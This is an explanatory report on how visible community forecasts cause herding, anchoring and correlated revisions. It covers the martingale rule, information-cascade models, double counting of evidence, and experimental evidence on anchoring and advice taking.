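# Herding and anchoring on visible community forecasts, and how they make revisions move together

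## What is a community forecast, and how should it change over time?

A community forecast is a single number that summarises what the members of a forecasting platform or expert panel currently expect, such as a 35% chance that a ceasefire lasts until June. Many platforms show this number to everyone, including people who have not yet given a forecast of their own. Those people may move towards it, for good reasons or bad, and then the group's number depends partly on its own earlier values. Economists and psychologists call this herding and anchoring. It can leave a crowd with much less independent judgement than its size suggests, and it can make the crowd slow to respond to news, so that its forecast keeps moving in the same direction for weeks. Forecasts can also move this way when nobody is copying, so to recognise copying we need to know how a forecast would change without it.

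### What platforms, markets and panels publish

Metaculus is an online platform whose members give probabilities for precisely worded questions and receive scores once the answers are known. According to its *FAQ*, the "Community Prediction" is the median of members' latest forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. It can change even when no member changes their mind. In Metaculus's example, Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, which gives a community forecast of 70%. Cedar joins on the second day with 20%, and the median drops to 60%. Bailey withdraws after the third day, leaving 80% and 20%, and the median drops to 50%.

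Prediction markets such as Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold get their forecasts from trading. A "Yes" share pays 100 cents if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a trader who believes the chance is 70% has a reason to buy at 62 cents, and buying pushes the price up. A price of X cents therefore implies a probability of about X% (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, 2026).

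Market prices match real frequencies only approximately. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), an analysis of 353 million trades, found that prices in political markets are persistently too close to 50%. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, found that Kalshi's sports prices match real frequencies well in the middle of a contract's life but much less well near its end.

Expert panels are older than platforms like Metaculus. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected economists' forecasts of US inflation, output and unemployment since the late 1960s, and researchers usually work with the panel's mean. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010) point out in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* that panel members do not see that mean when they submit their own forecasts. This matters when comparing the panel with Metaculus, where forecasters can see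 the community forecast.

### Why averaging helps, and when it stops helping

In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton looked at 787 guesses of an ox's weight and found that the middle one was within nine pounds of the truth. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, retell the story and give the usual explanation: when some people guess too high and others too low, their errors cancel. An exact identity lies behind this. For forecasts $f_1, \dots, f_n$ with average $\bar f$, and a true value $x$,

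$$(\bar f - x)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i - x)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2 .$$

The crowd's squared error equals the average member's squared error minus the variance of the forecasts. *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise* illustrates this with two groups of three people guessing a quantity whose true value is 0. The first group guesses 12, −14 and 3, and the second guesses 0, −2 and 1. The average member's squared error is 116 in the first group and 1.67 in the second, but both group averages miss by a third of a unit because the first group's large errors happen to nearly cancel.

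Now suppose the wild group sees its own average and everyone moves halfway towards it. The guesses become roughly 6.2, −6.8 and 1.7. Every member is closer to the truth, and the average squared error falls from 116 to 29, but the group's average does not change.

In that example the errors were already on the table before anyone copied. If people copy as they arrive, early errors also pass into later forecasts, and the errors stop being independent. Let each forecast have error variance $\sigma^2$, and let any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average's error is then

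$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

With $\rho = 0$ this variance shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows. With $\rho = 0.2$ it never falls below a fifth of one person's variance, however many people join. The effective number of independent forecasts, meaning how many unrelated forecasts would be as informative as the correlated ones, is $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.2$, a hundred forecasts are about as informative as five independent ones, and so are a thousand. Clemen and Winkler (1985) analysed the general problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and also found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

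Copying is only one way for errors to become correlated. Wang and colleagues note that forecasts rarely fall neatly on opposite sides of the truth, because forecasters tend to use similar methods on overlapping information. Two people who read the same misleading article can make the same mistake without seeing each other's forecasts.

### How one person's forecast should change

For a single forecaster there is a strict rule about revisions, where a revision is the change in a forecast from one date to the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, named it in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Let $H$ be the event in question and $E$ a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up tomorrow. Since $H$ must happen either with $E$ or without it,

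$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \neg E)\,P(\neg E).$$

The left side is today's probability, and the right side is the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. If that average were higher than today's probability, the forecaster would already have reason to raise today's probability.

*Beliefs Across Time*, by Denain and Steinhardt, uses a weather example. Every Monday you give a 50% chance of rain on Friday. After watching the television forecast, you say 60% on Tuesday in half the weeks and 40% in the other half. The Tuesday numbers average 50%, so they are consistent with Monday's. If you had said 55% on Mondays and kept the same Tuesday numbers, you could not have been right on both days, because it rains on half of the Fridays if the Tuesday numbers are accurate. Mathematicians call a sequence of forecasts a martingale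 if the expected value of the next forecast, given the forecasts so far, equals the current one: $E[p_{t+1} \mid p_1, \dots, p_t] = p_t$.

The two possible revisions need not be equally likely. Suppose your forecast today is 80%. There is a four in five chance that mildly encouraging evidence will raise it to 85%, and a one in five chance that a setback will lower it to 60%. The average of tomorrow's possible forecasts, weighted by probability, is $0.8 \times 85 + 0.2 \times 60 = 80$, the same as today's forecast. Tomorrow's revision will *probably* be upwards, but the average revision must still be zero.

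Joe Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) applies the rule to people who become much more worried about AI each time a new model such as GPT-4 comes out. Their reaction makes sense if the model's abilities surprised them, but if they expected such a model, their earlier estimate should already have reflected most of that worry.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) also gives a rule for how much a forecast should move in total, measured by squaring each revision and adding up the squares over the life of a question. For a forecaster who starts at probability $p$, updates correctly and eventually learns the answer, this sum must average $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a starting forecast of 50%. A single jump from 50% to 100% gives a sum of 0.25, whereas ten steps of five points give only 0.025. One slow climb doesn't show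 that a forecaster is updating incorrectly, because the rule applies to the average and their other questions may have large jumps. But if nearly all their questions end in slow climbs or slow declines, their forecasts are moving too little for how much they end up knowing.

### Runs and predictable drift

The blogger Scott Alexander noticed that the forecast on a Metaculus question about a wartime occupation fell almost every day. He reasoned that if a share price fell for twenty days in a row, somebody would bet on a further fall and end the pattern. The forum post *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* examined his puzzle, and a commenter there replied with the example of a market on whether a ten-sided die, rolled once a day, will show a 0 within the first ten rolls.

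With $n$ rolls left and no 0 so far, the correct probability that a 0 will come up is $1 - 0.9^n$. It starts at 65%. If no 0 comes up, it falls to 61% after the first roll, then to 57, 52, 47, 41, 34, 27, 19, 10 and, after the last roll, 0. Each forecast is correct on its day. On the first day, there is a 90% chance of losing about 3.9 points and a 10% chance of gaining about 34.9, so the expected change is zero.

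In about 35% of such questions, a 0 never comes up and the forecast falls for ten straight days. A reader who looked only at those questions would think the forecasters had been slow to update. The same pattern appears in reverse after a takeover bid, when the target's share price jumps most of the way to the offer and then edges up as the chance of the deal collapsing shrinks.

Alexander suspected instead that old forecasts were slowing Metaculus's response to news. Suppose many people forecast 80% at the start of the war, and events soon make 10% the right answer. The old forecasts stay in the pool, and each day a few newcomers add a 10%. With a hundred old forecasts, ten newcomers a day and a plain average, the published number falls from 80% to 74%, 68% and 64% over three days. No chance of a jump upwards balances this decline, so anyone who knew the news and the averaging method could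 have predicted on the first day that the number would fall.

That is predictable drift, meaning movement in a forecast whose direction one could have foreseen from information already available. On a chart, it can look just like the die example. Telling them apart requires gathering many comparable questions, including those whose forecasts jumped the other way, and checking whether the average next revision is zero.

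### Why an average of many people can break the rule

The martingale discussion above concerns one person's beliefs. A community forecast is an aggregate rather than any one person's belief, and it can drift even when each member updates perfectly.

Augenblick and Rabin use the example of two coin tosses and the chance that both come up heads, which starts at 25%. The coins could also be split between two people, with Ann seeing only the first and Ben only the second, and each reporting the probability that both are heads. If both coins are heads, each says 50%, so the average is 50%. Ann is right to be unsure, since her next revision will take her to 100% or to 0% with equal chance. But once both have looked, the average is 50% only if both coins are heads, so an onlooker who knows the set-up can tell that it is about to become 100%. If the coins differ, one person says 50% and the other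 0%, and the onlooker can tell that the average of 25% is about to become 0%.

The average in this example is not extreme enough in either direction, and this is generally true of such averages. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) cites a proof by Ranjan and Gneiting that a weighted average of different, individually reliable probability forecasts is under-confident. Coibion and Gorodnichenko derive a similar result for panels that forecast quantities. Each member gets a noisy reading of the economy and sensibly gives it only partial weight. Averaging across the panel removes the noise, but the readings still get only partial weight. The mean forecast therefore moves only part of the way towards what the panel's combined evidence supports, then moves further in the same direction later.

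A published number can make this worse. Allen, Morris and Shin (2006), in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, study people who have both public and private information. Suppose everyone knows a public estimate of 40 and has a private estimate of equal reliability, and the private estimates average out to the true value, 60. Each person averages the two estimates, so the group's average is 50. If they are then asked to guess the group's average, each knows that everyone else has also seen the 40 and gives it more weight, so the average guess is 45. People therefore put more weight on public information when predicting the group's average than when predicting the true value.

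If every member had all the available information and used it well, they would all hold the same belief, and the rule would also apply to their average. Economists call this assumption full-information rational expectations. Successive revisions of a forecast for one event should then be uncorrelated, which is the benchmark in VoxEU's *How often do forecasters change their minds?*. Drift in an average shows that the assumption doesn't hold, but it doesn't show that any individual is irrational.

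### Correlated revisions and what lies behind them

Revisions can be correlated across people, when many forecasters revise in the same direction on the same date. They can also be correlated across dates, when the community forecast tends to move in the same direction today as it did yesterday.

Revisions can be correlated across people without being correlated across dates, and vice versa. If a surprising poll comes out and all the members raise their forecasts by five points that afternoon, their revisions are perfectly correlated across people, but the aggregate may then not change until the next surprise. If instead ten members each read the poll on a different day and raise their forecasts then, no two of them move together, but their average rises for ten days in a row. Correlation across dates is harder to justify than correlation across people, which shared evidence should produce.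 However, the example of Ann and Ben shows that correlation across dates can arise without any copying.

This report uses four terms to distinguish the possible causes. *Following* is giving weight to other people's forecasts, whether or not they deserve it. *Herding* is moving one's stated forecast towards others' by more than the information in them warrants, or for reasons other than accuracy. *Anchoring* is the influence of a previously seen number on a later estimate, even when the number carries no information. A *stale forecast* is one that still counts in the aggregate although its author has not reconsidered it since news arrived. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction when a question first opens, so that early forecasts don't bias later ones. To limit stale forecasts, it also withdraws those that their authors neither update nor reaffirm.

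Different causes can produce the same change in a community forecast, which makes them hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose every member of a platform forecasts 40%, and then news arrives that would move anyone studying the question alone to 60%. The next morning the community forecast is 50%. Perhaps half the members have moved to 60% and the other half haven't logged in. Perhaps everyone has reconsidered but stopped halfway, out of respect for what others might know. They may all privately believe 60% and say 50% to avoid standing out, or seeing 40% on the screen may have lowered estimates they thought were independent. It's also possible that 50% is the right forecast given the news, and that someone working alone who says 60% has misread it.

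A list of the individual forecasts would expose the stale ones, since half would be at 40% and half at 60%, whereas in all the other cases everyone is at 50%. Coibion and Gorodnichenko ran into the same difficulty with economists' forecasts. They considered panels whose members update only now and then, panels whose members get noisy information, and panels whose members avoid big changes to give their clients a consistent story. In all three, the error that remains in the average forecast is proportional to its last revision.

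## When does it make sense to follow earlier forecasters?

Other people's forecasts are evidence. If forty people have studied a question and most of them expect a Yes, a newcomer who has read one article about it should usually move towards Yes. How far to move depends on how much the forty learned independently and how much they took from each other, which newcomers often can't tell. Economists have worked on this problem since the early 1990s, and their first models describe groups that use almost none of their members' information even though every member reasons correctly.

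### Why two matching choices can be enough

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The next person infers from this that the first tip favoured A. Her own tip for B cancels it out, so she goes by the 51% and chooses A as well. She would have chosen A whatever her tip, so the people behind her learn nothing from her choice. They are all in the same position she was in, and all 100 end up at A.

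This is an information cascade, in which each person rationally ignores their own evidence because earlier choices outweigh it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, independently developed the same idea in a model simple enough to work through by hand. In their model, people decide whether to adopt something new, but predicting Yes or No works the same way.

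Suppose the question is whether a bill will pass, and at the start both answers are equally likely. Each person has a private signal, such as a conversation with a different legislator, that points to the right answer 70% of the time. People announce Yes or No one after another. Each person hears the earlier announcements but not the reasons for them. Everyone only wants to be right, and anyone who thinks the two answers are equally likely tosses a coin.

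Dora goes first and has only her own signal, so she announces it. Eli can infer her signal. If his own signal agrees, he makes the same announcement. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel and he tosses a coin.

If Dora and Eli have made different announcements, their signals must have been different too. The signals cancel, and Fay, who is next, is in the same position as Dora was. But suppose they both said Yes. Fay knows that Dora had a Yes signal. Eli either had one as well or had a No signal and tossed a coin. If the bill is going to pass, the chance of Eli saying Yes after Dora was $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$. If it isn't, the chance was $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$. The odds in favour of Yes are therefore

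$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.85}{0.65} \approx 3.05,$$

which is a probability of about 75%. If Fay's own signal is No, she multiplies these odds by $0.3/0.7$ and gets 1.31, or 57%. She still says Yes. Since she would have said Yes with either signal, Gil, who comes after her, learns nothing from her announcement. He has the same evidence as she had plus his own signal, so he says Yes too, and so does everyone after him.

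To find out how often the group settles on the wrong answer, suppose the bill will in fact pass. The chance that Dora and Eli both say Yes is $0.7 \times 0.85 = 0.595$. The chance that they both say No is $0.3 \times 0.65 = 0.195$. In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree, and the next two people start again from the beginning. The chance that the group eventually settles on No is therefore

$$\frac{0.195}{0.195 + 0.595} \approx 0.247.$$

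A person guessing alone would be wrong 30% of the time, and a thousand people guessing in turn, each seeing the earlier guesses, are only slightly more reliable. If 101 people wrote down their signals without seeing anyone else's and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in ten thousand questions. Even when each signal is right 90% of the time, people who guess in turn still settle on the wrong answer in about 6% of cases.

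The crowd's unanimity is also very weak evidence. A thousand people saying Yes gives odds of 3.05 to 1, whereas two independent Yes signals would give 5.4 to 1. By that measure, the effective number of independent forecasts is less than two.

Everyone in the queue, including Fay, makes the best choice they can for themselves, but if Fay had announced her own signal, Gil and everyone after him would have had more information. Banerjee calls this loss to others the herd externality. He finds that people who don't yet know their places in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

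It also matters who goes first. If Dora's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, Eli should follow Dora even when his own signal disagrees. The whole queue then copies Dora and is wrong 29% of the time. If Dora's signal is right only 69% of the time, Eli should go by his own signal, and Fay can learn from both. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that everyone from Fay onwards is better off with the slightly less accurate leader. A respected expert who publishes a forecast early can therefore leave a group with less information than a less respected one would.

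### Do people behave this way in experiments?

Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the model in a laboratory. One urn held two light balls and one dark ball, and another held two dark balls and one light one. The experimenters rolled a die to choose an urn. Six participants took turns looking privately at one ball drawn from it and guessing the urn aloud, and each earned $2 for a correct guess. A single ball indicated the right urn two-thirds of the time. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses made one possible. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment, added a version that rewarded people for conforming, and also observed substantial cascades.

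*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments to examine how people handle the hard case, where the earlier guesses favour one answer and their own signal favours the other, which a count of cascades doesn't show. When following others was the better choice, participants failed to do it more than half the time. On average, they went against their own signal only if the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although anything above 1 to 1 should have been enough.

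*Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel, 2012) agreed with Weizsäcker about the direction of the error but found it to be much smaller. Weizsäcker had estimated the signals' reliability from how they happened to turn out in each experiment, while the participants knew the true reliability. Luck can distort such estimates in a small experiment. In four of the set-ups, the estimates implied that even the first person in the queue should contradict their own signal, which can't be right.

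Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the true values and a nearly identical collection of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. They found that when following others was the better choice, participants did so 60% of the time, rather than the 44% estimated earlier, and earned 87% of what they could have. When their own signal was the better guide, participants followed it 92% of the time. In a separate experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, the same researchers found hardly any bias towards people's own signals.

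People in these experiments follow others, if anything slightly less than they should. But the problem is easier in the laboratory than on a forecasting platform, because participants know how reliable everyone's signal is, that each person has exactly one, and in what order people guessed.

### Why probability forecasts are different

The cascade starts because listeners can't tell from a Yes how sure the speaker is. Suppose Dora, Eli and Fay give probabilities instead. Dora has a Yes signal and says 70%. Eli says 84% if his signal is also Yes and 50% if it is No. If he says 84% and Fay has a No signal, hers cancels one of the two Yes signals, so she says 70%. Gil sees the forecast fall from 84% to 70% and can tell that Fay had a No signal, which would have been lost if she could only say Yes or No.

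The arithmetic is easier in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. For a probability $p$, the log-odds are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.85 and 30% becomes −0.85. The advantage of this scale is that independent pieces of evidence simply add up. Let $x_t$ be the log-odds that person $t$ would give on their own signal alone, and $\ell_t$ the log-odds they report after taking account of everyone before them. Then the correct rule is

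$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + x_t .$$

Each person takes the latest forecast and adds their own evidence. They can ignore the earlier forecasts because the latest one already includes them.

In the formula, $x_t$ is what forecasters call a person's *independent impression*, which is what the person would believe from their own study of the question, setting others' opinions aside. The term for $\ell_t$ is their *all-things-considered view*, which is what they believe after also giving weight to others' opinions.

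Lee (1993), in *On the convergence of informational cascades*, proved that when people's choices reveal their beliefs in this way, a group that reasons correctly almost surely reaches the truth. Smith and Sørensen (2000) showed that a group can also correct its mistakes when people can only say Yes or No, as long as there is always some chance that the next person has very strong private evidence. Somebody with such evidence will eventually disagree with a mistaken crowd, and the people who choose later will understand why.

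Eyster and Rabin (2010) show that people who reason correctly can't often be very confident in a wrong answer. Suppose both answers are equally likely at the start and the true answer is No. Then the chance that a particular member of the group gives Yes a probability of at least $q$ is at most $(1-q)/q$, which is about 1% for $q = 99\%$. The Yes-or-No cascade obeys this limit. It is wrong a quarter of the time, but nobody who understands it is more than 75% sure from the crowd's agreement alone.

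The same paper also shows that a finer forecast scale lowers the limit on how often a group can wrongly settle on 100%. When signals are right 70% of the time, that limit is 2.3% of cases for forecasts in steps of ten percentage points and about 0.2% for forecasts in whole percentage points.

However, a fine scale only helps if people have a reason to use it. Huck and Oechssler (1997), in *Informational Cascades with Continuous Action Spaces*, describe a case where they don't. People choose any point on a circle and do better the closer they get to a hidden point. Each person has a signal about which of two arcs contains the hidden point. The best choice is always the middle of one of the arcs, so everyone picks one of those two midpoints and a cascade eventually starts, just as it does when the only choices are Yes and No. With three kinds of signal and three arcs, people would choose other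 points too, and there would be no cascade.

Someone who wants to give an accurate probability should change it whenever they learn something relevant. Their forecast then reveals their evidence, unless they round heavily or don't bother with small changes. This makes it harder to explain agreement among AI forecasters as an information cascade, since many of them publish probabilities or dates.

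### Counting the same evidence several times

Gil could recover Fay's signal because he knew the order of the forecasts and that each one included those before it. People who don't consider how forecasts depend on each other can count the same evidence more than once. Suppose someone starts with no opinion and sees 70% on a forecasting platform, 70% in an expert's newsletter and 70% on a prediction market. If the three forecasts were based on independent evidence, the right conclusion would be 93%. But if the expert got the number from the platform and the traders got it from the expert, the evidence only supports 70%.

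Eyster and Rabin work out what happens when everyone in a queue makes this mistake. Each person treats every earlier forecast as an independent impression, although from Eli onwards they are all all-things-considered views. In log-odds, the first four forecasts are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\ell_1 &= x_1\\
\ell_2 &= \ell_1 + x_2 = x_1 + x_2\\
\ell_3 &= \ell_1 + \ell_2 + x_3 = 2x_1 + x_2 + x_3\\
\ell_4 &= \ell_1 + \ell_2 + \ell_3 + x_4 = 4x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 + x_4 .
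\end{aligned}
$$

Eli makes no error, because Dora's forecast was based only on her own signal. Fay counts Dora's signal twice, once in Dora's forecast and once in Eli's. Gil counts Dora's signal four times and Eli's twice. The weight on Dora's signal doubles with each new person, and it always equals the combined weight on everyone else's signals. If Dora has a Yes signal and everybody after her has an equally strong No signal, the forecast drops to 50% with Eli and stays there no matter how many people follow.

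In the table, Dora and Eli have Yes signals and the next four people have No signals. A Yes signal alone would justify a forecast of 70%, and a No signal alone would justify 30%. The example assumes that stronger signals could have occurred, so nobody finds an 84% forecast suspicious.

| Person | Private signal | Correct forecast | Forecast with double counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | Yes | 70% | 70% |
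| Eli | Yes | 84% | 84% |
| Fay | No | 70% | 84% |
| Gil | No | 50% | 97% |
| Hana | No | 30% | 99.9% |
| Ivan | No | 16% | over 99.99% |

By Hana's turn most of the signals point to No, but the group is almost certain of Yes.

Eyster and Rabin also simulated queues in which signals ranged from nearly worthless to nearly conclusive. About 11% of the groups that double counted became certain of the wrong answer. By the tenth person, 11% of the double-counting groups gave the true answer a probability of 5% or less, compared with 0.2% of groups that reasoned correctly. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) apply the same idea to shoppers who assume that every buyer of a popular product found out independently that it is good.

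If the forecast of a group that double counts stays between 90% and 99% for a long time, the answer it favours is probably wrong. Double counting should quickly have pushed the forecast above 99%, and only a long run of private signals pointing the other way could have held it down.

More evidence doesn't necessarily fix the problem either. In another version of the model, three people take turns forever and get a new signal each time. Any of them would eventually learn the truth by ignoring the other two, but together they can become certain of the wrong answer. Seeing other people's forecasts can therefore leave them worse off, whereas people who reason correctly are never worse off on average for seeing them.

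DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) described a similar error, which they called persuasion bias, in groups whose members talk to each other repeatedly. People treat repeated information as if it were new, so someone with many listeners has more influence than their knowledge justifies.

Eyster and Rabin say their own version is too extreme to be realistic, since it assumes that nobody ever notices the repetition. It also assumes that people add up evidence, when many would simply average it. Suppose each person instead gives the average of all the earlier forecasts and their own signal, with equal weight on each. This prevents the overconfidence, because forecasts no longer move toward 0% or 100%, but the first forecaster still has too much influence. Dora's signal makes up half of every later forecast, even the thousandth.

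The laboratory finding that people give others' choices slightly too little weight relative to their own signals doesn't rule out double counting. Someone can give the crowd too little weight overall and still, by double counting, give its first few members too much weight compared with the rest.

### A frozen belief and a drifting one

Cascades and double counting can both leave a crowd stuck on the wrong answer, but the forecasts get there differently. In the Yes-or-No cascade, an observer who understands the situation puts the chance of Yes at 75% after the first two Yes announcements, and the third and later ones don't change it. That belief may be wrong, but nobody can foresee which way it will move next.

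When people give probabilities and reason correctly, their forecasts move, but the expected change is zero. After Dora's 70% and Eli's 84%, Fay has a 64% chance of getting a Yes signal and saying 93%, and a 36% chance of getting a No signal and saying 70%. Weighted by those chances, her forecast averages 84%, the same as Eli's, so the martingale rule holds.

If Fay double counts, she says 97% with a Yes signal and 84% with a No signal. The average is 92%. Her forecast can rise but not fall, and anyone who knows how she reasons can predict this before she speaks. Eyster and Rabin prove that this holds generally in their model, where forecasts tend to move further from 50%. Bohren (2016) also finds that the martingale rule can fail when people misjudge how others learn.

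A rational cascade therefore can't explain a community forecast that drifts predictably upwards for weeks. The drift could instead come from a mistake such as double counting, a lag such as stale forecasts, or averaging the forecasts of people who each know different things, as with Ann and Ben and their coins.

The two kinds of crowd also respond differently to news. Suppose a Yes cascade has been running for a thousand people when a newspaper reports that the bill is in trouble, and such reports are right 60% of the time. The report is less reliable than any one person's private signal, but it still lowers the odds of Yes from 3.05 to 2.03. The next person with a No signal now puts the chance of Yes at 47% and says No, while someone with a Yes signal still says Yes. The cascade ends because people's announcements reveal their signals again. Any public report that is right more than 57%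 of the time would have ended it, because the thousand people who joined the cascade added no evidence to what Dora and Eli provided.

This fragility limits the harm cascades do. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when private signals are right 75% of the time and there is no public news, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% with an average of one equally reliable public signal per thousand people, and to 98% with an average of ten. News helps less reliably if it comes before anyone has chosen, because a weak public signal can then make the first few choices less informative and leave some later people worse off.

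Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a New Mexico village as a possible real cascade. The share of its growers planting a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% by 1949. The corn yielded three times as much as the old variety, but the villagers decided it tasted worse. The quick reversal fits a cascade, though the growers may simply have tried the corn and disliked it.

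Double counting makes a crowd much harder to move. If Hana, at 99.9%, reads the same newspaper report, she lowers her forecast to 99.8%.

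## How does a displayed number influence people beyond the information it carries?

Real people respond even to numbers that contain no evidence. The people in the models so far respond only to evidence, though they sometimes misjudge how much a forecast contains. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked participants to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who got a 10 and 45% among people who got a 65. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

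One way to measure anchoring is to divide the gap between the two groups' estimates by the gap between their anchors. The result would be 0% if people ignored the anchor and 100% if they repeated it. For the wheel it is 20/55, or 36%. *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* describes an experiment by Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) on the length of the Mississippi, where the result was 62%. People who first considered whether the river was longer or shorter than 70 miles gave a median estimate of 300 miles, and people who first considered 2,000 miles gave a median of 1,500.

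Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated 13 psychology experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten of the effects replicated consistently, and the anchoring effect was larger than in the original study. The table's last column applies the same measure to the average estimates.

| Quantity | Low anchor | High anchor | Estimate after low anchor | Estimate after high anchor | Anchoring |
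|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | 100 | 50,000 | 3,200 | 26,700 | 47% |
| Population of Chicago | 200,000 | 5 million | 1.03 million | 3.00 million | 41% |
| Height of Mount Everest (feet) | 2,000 | 45,500 | 11,800 | 34,500 | 52% |
| San Francisco to New York (miles) | 1,500 | 6,000 | 2,850 | 3,990 | 25% |

These questions gave the anchors in true statements, such as that Everest is lower than 45,500 feet. Some people may have assumed the answer was somewhere near 45,500 feet because the question mentioned it. The wheel experiment rules out that explanation, so it isolates the effect of the number better, even though it was much smaller.

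Anchoring is less dependable in other settings. The statistics blog Data Colada discusses a replication in which people considered either 10 or 50 cents, then named the payment they would want for listening to an unpleasant noise. The effect was about half the original size, and the data were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Researchers also repeated two studies of subliminal anchors, which people don't consciously notice, and found no effect.

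### Why an irrelevant number has any effect

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. They asked students to estimate a product within five seconds. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The right answer is 40,320. Both groups presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then guessed upwards, but not far enough.

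If people stop adjusting from an anchor too soon, rewarding them for accuracy should make them adjust more. Epley and Gilovich (2005) found this effect when people chose their own starting point, such as 1776 for the year of George Washington's election, but not when the experimenter supplied one. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) later found that rewards also increase adjustment from supplied anchors if people know which way to adjust.

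Mussweiler and Strack proposed that comparing a quantity with an anchor brings to mind facts that fit the anchor. In one experiment, they asked Germans whether the average German car cost more or less than a certain amount. People were quicker to recognise words like "Mercedes" after a high amount and words like "Golf" after a low one. By this account, someone who sees a 70% forecast for a ceasefire thinks first of reasons why it might hold, and so comes to believe that it is more likely.

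Frederick and Mochon (2012), in *A Scale Distortion Theory of Anchoring*, argue that the anchor often changes only how people use the scale. Someone who has just estimated a raccoon's weight at 20 pounds may give a lower weight for a giraffe because 1,000 pounds now sounds like a lot, even though they picture the giraffe as the same size. In their experiments, the anchor affected answers on the same scale but not related judgements on other scales. A forecaster affected in this way would publish a different probability without being any more or less worried about the event.

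### Separating anchoring from learning

Moving towards a community forecast is often sensible because the forecast carries information, so the movement alone doesn't show anchoring. Testing for anchoring requires a number that people know is random, since such a number should have no effect on someone who is only learning from others.

Suppose three groups forecast whether a regulator will approve a drug by June. The first group sees no number and averages 30%. The second sees a randomly spun wheel stop at 60 and averages 34%. The third sees the same 60 labelled as the community forecast and averages 45%. Of the third group's 15-point movement, four points could be due to anchoring, and the other 11 reflect what people think the crowd knows and perhaps a wish to fit in. To find out whether 11 points is too many, the experimenters would have to repeat this over many questions and check which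 forecasts were more accurate. Some researchers have changed market prices at random, but that is a different test, because traders who don't know the change was random have a good reason to follow it.

*Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences*, by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), describes an experiment in which German legal professionals read about a shoplifting case and threw a pair of dice to set the prosecutor's demand in months. The dice were loaded to give 3 or 9. The average sentence was about five months after a 3 and eight months after a 9. The study was small, but it suggests that experience doesn't make people immune to anchoring.

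In most of these experiments, people had to compare the anchor with the answer, and the comparison seems to matter. Brewer and Chapman (2002) found that numbers people merely come across have a weak and unreliable effect. A community forecast is probably more like the anchors people had to compare with the answer, since most forecasters who see one will ask themselves whether it is too high or too low.

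### Why people give advice too little weight

It would be easy to conclude that people are too ready to follow any number they see. Research on advice points the other way. In a typical experiment, participants make an estimate, see somebody else's, and then give a final answer. The weight they give to the advice is

$$\frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}} .$$

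If Priya dates a treaty to 1800, her adviser says 1850 and she settles on 1815, she has given the advice a weight of 30%.

*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) used questions like this about historical dates and found average weights of roughly that size. Participants also gave more weight to advisers who had done better, and advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one. The weight is probably low partly because people know the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind the adviser's.

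If Priya and the adviser are equally reliable and make independent errors, she should average the two estimates, which would halve the variance of her error. With a weight of 30%, the variance falls to $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$ of its original value, so she still gets most of the benefit. The 30% weight is an average, and responses vary considerably. Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, found that people often keep their own estimate unchanged and at other times move halfway toward the advice.

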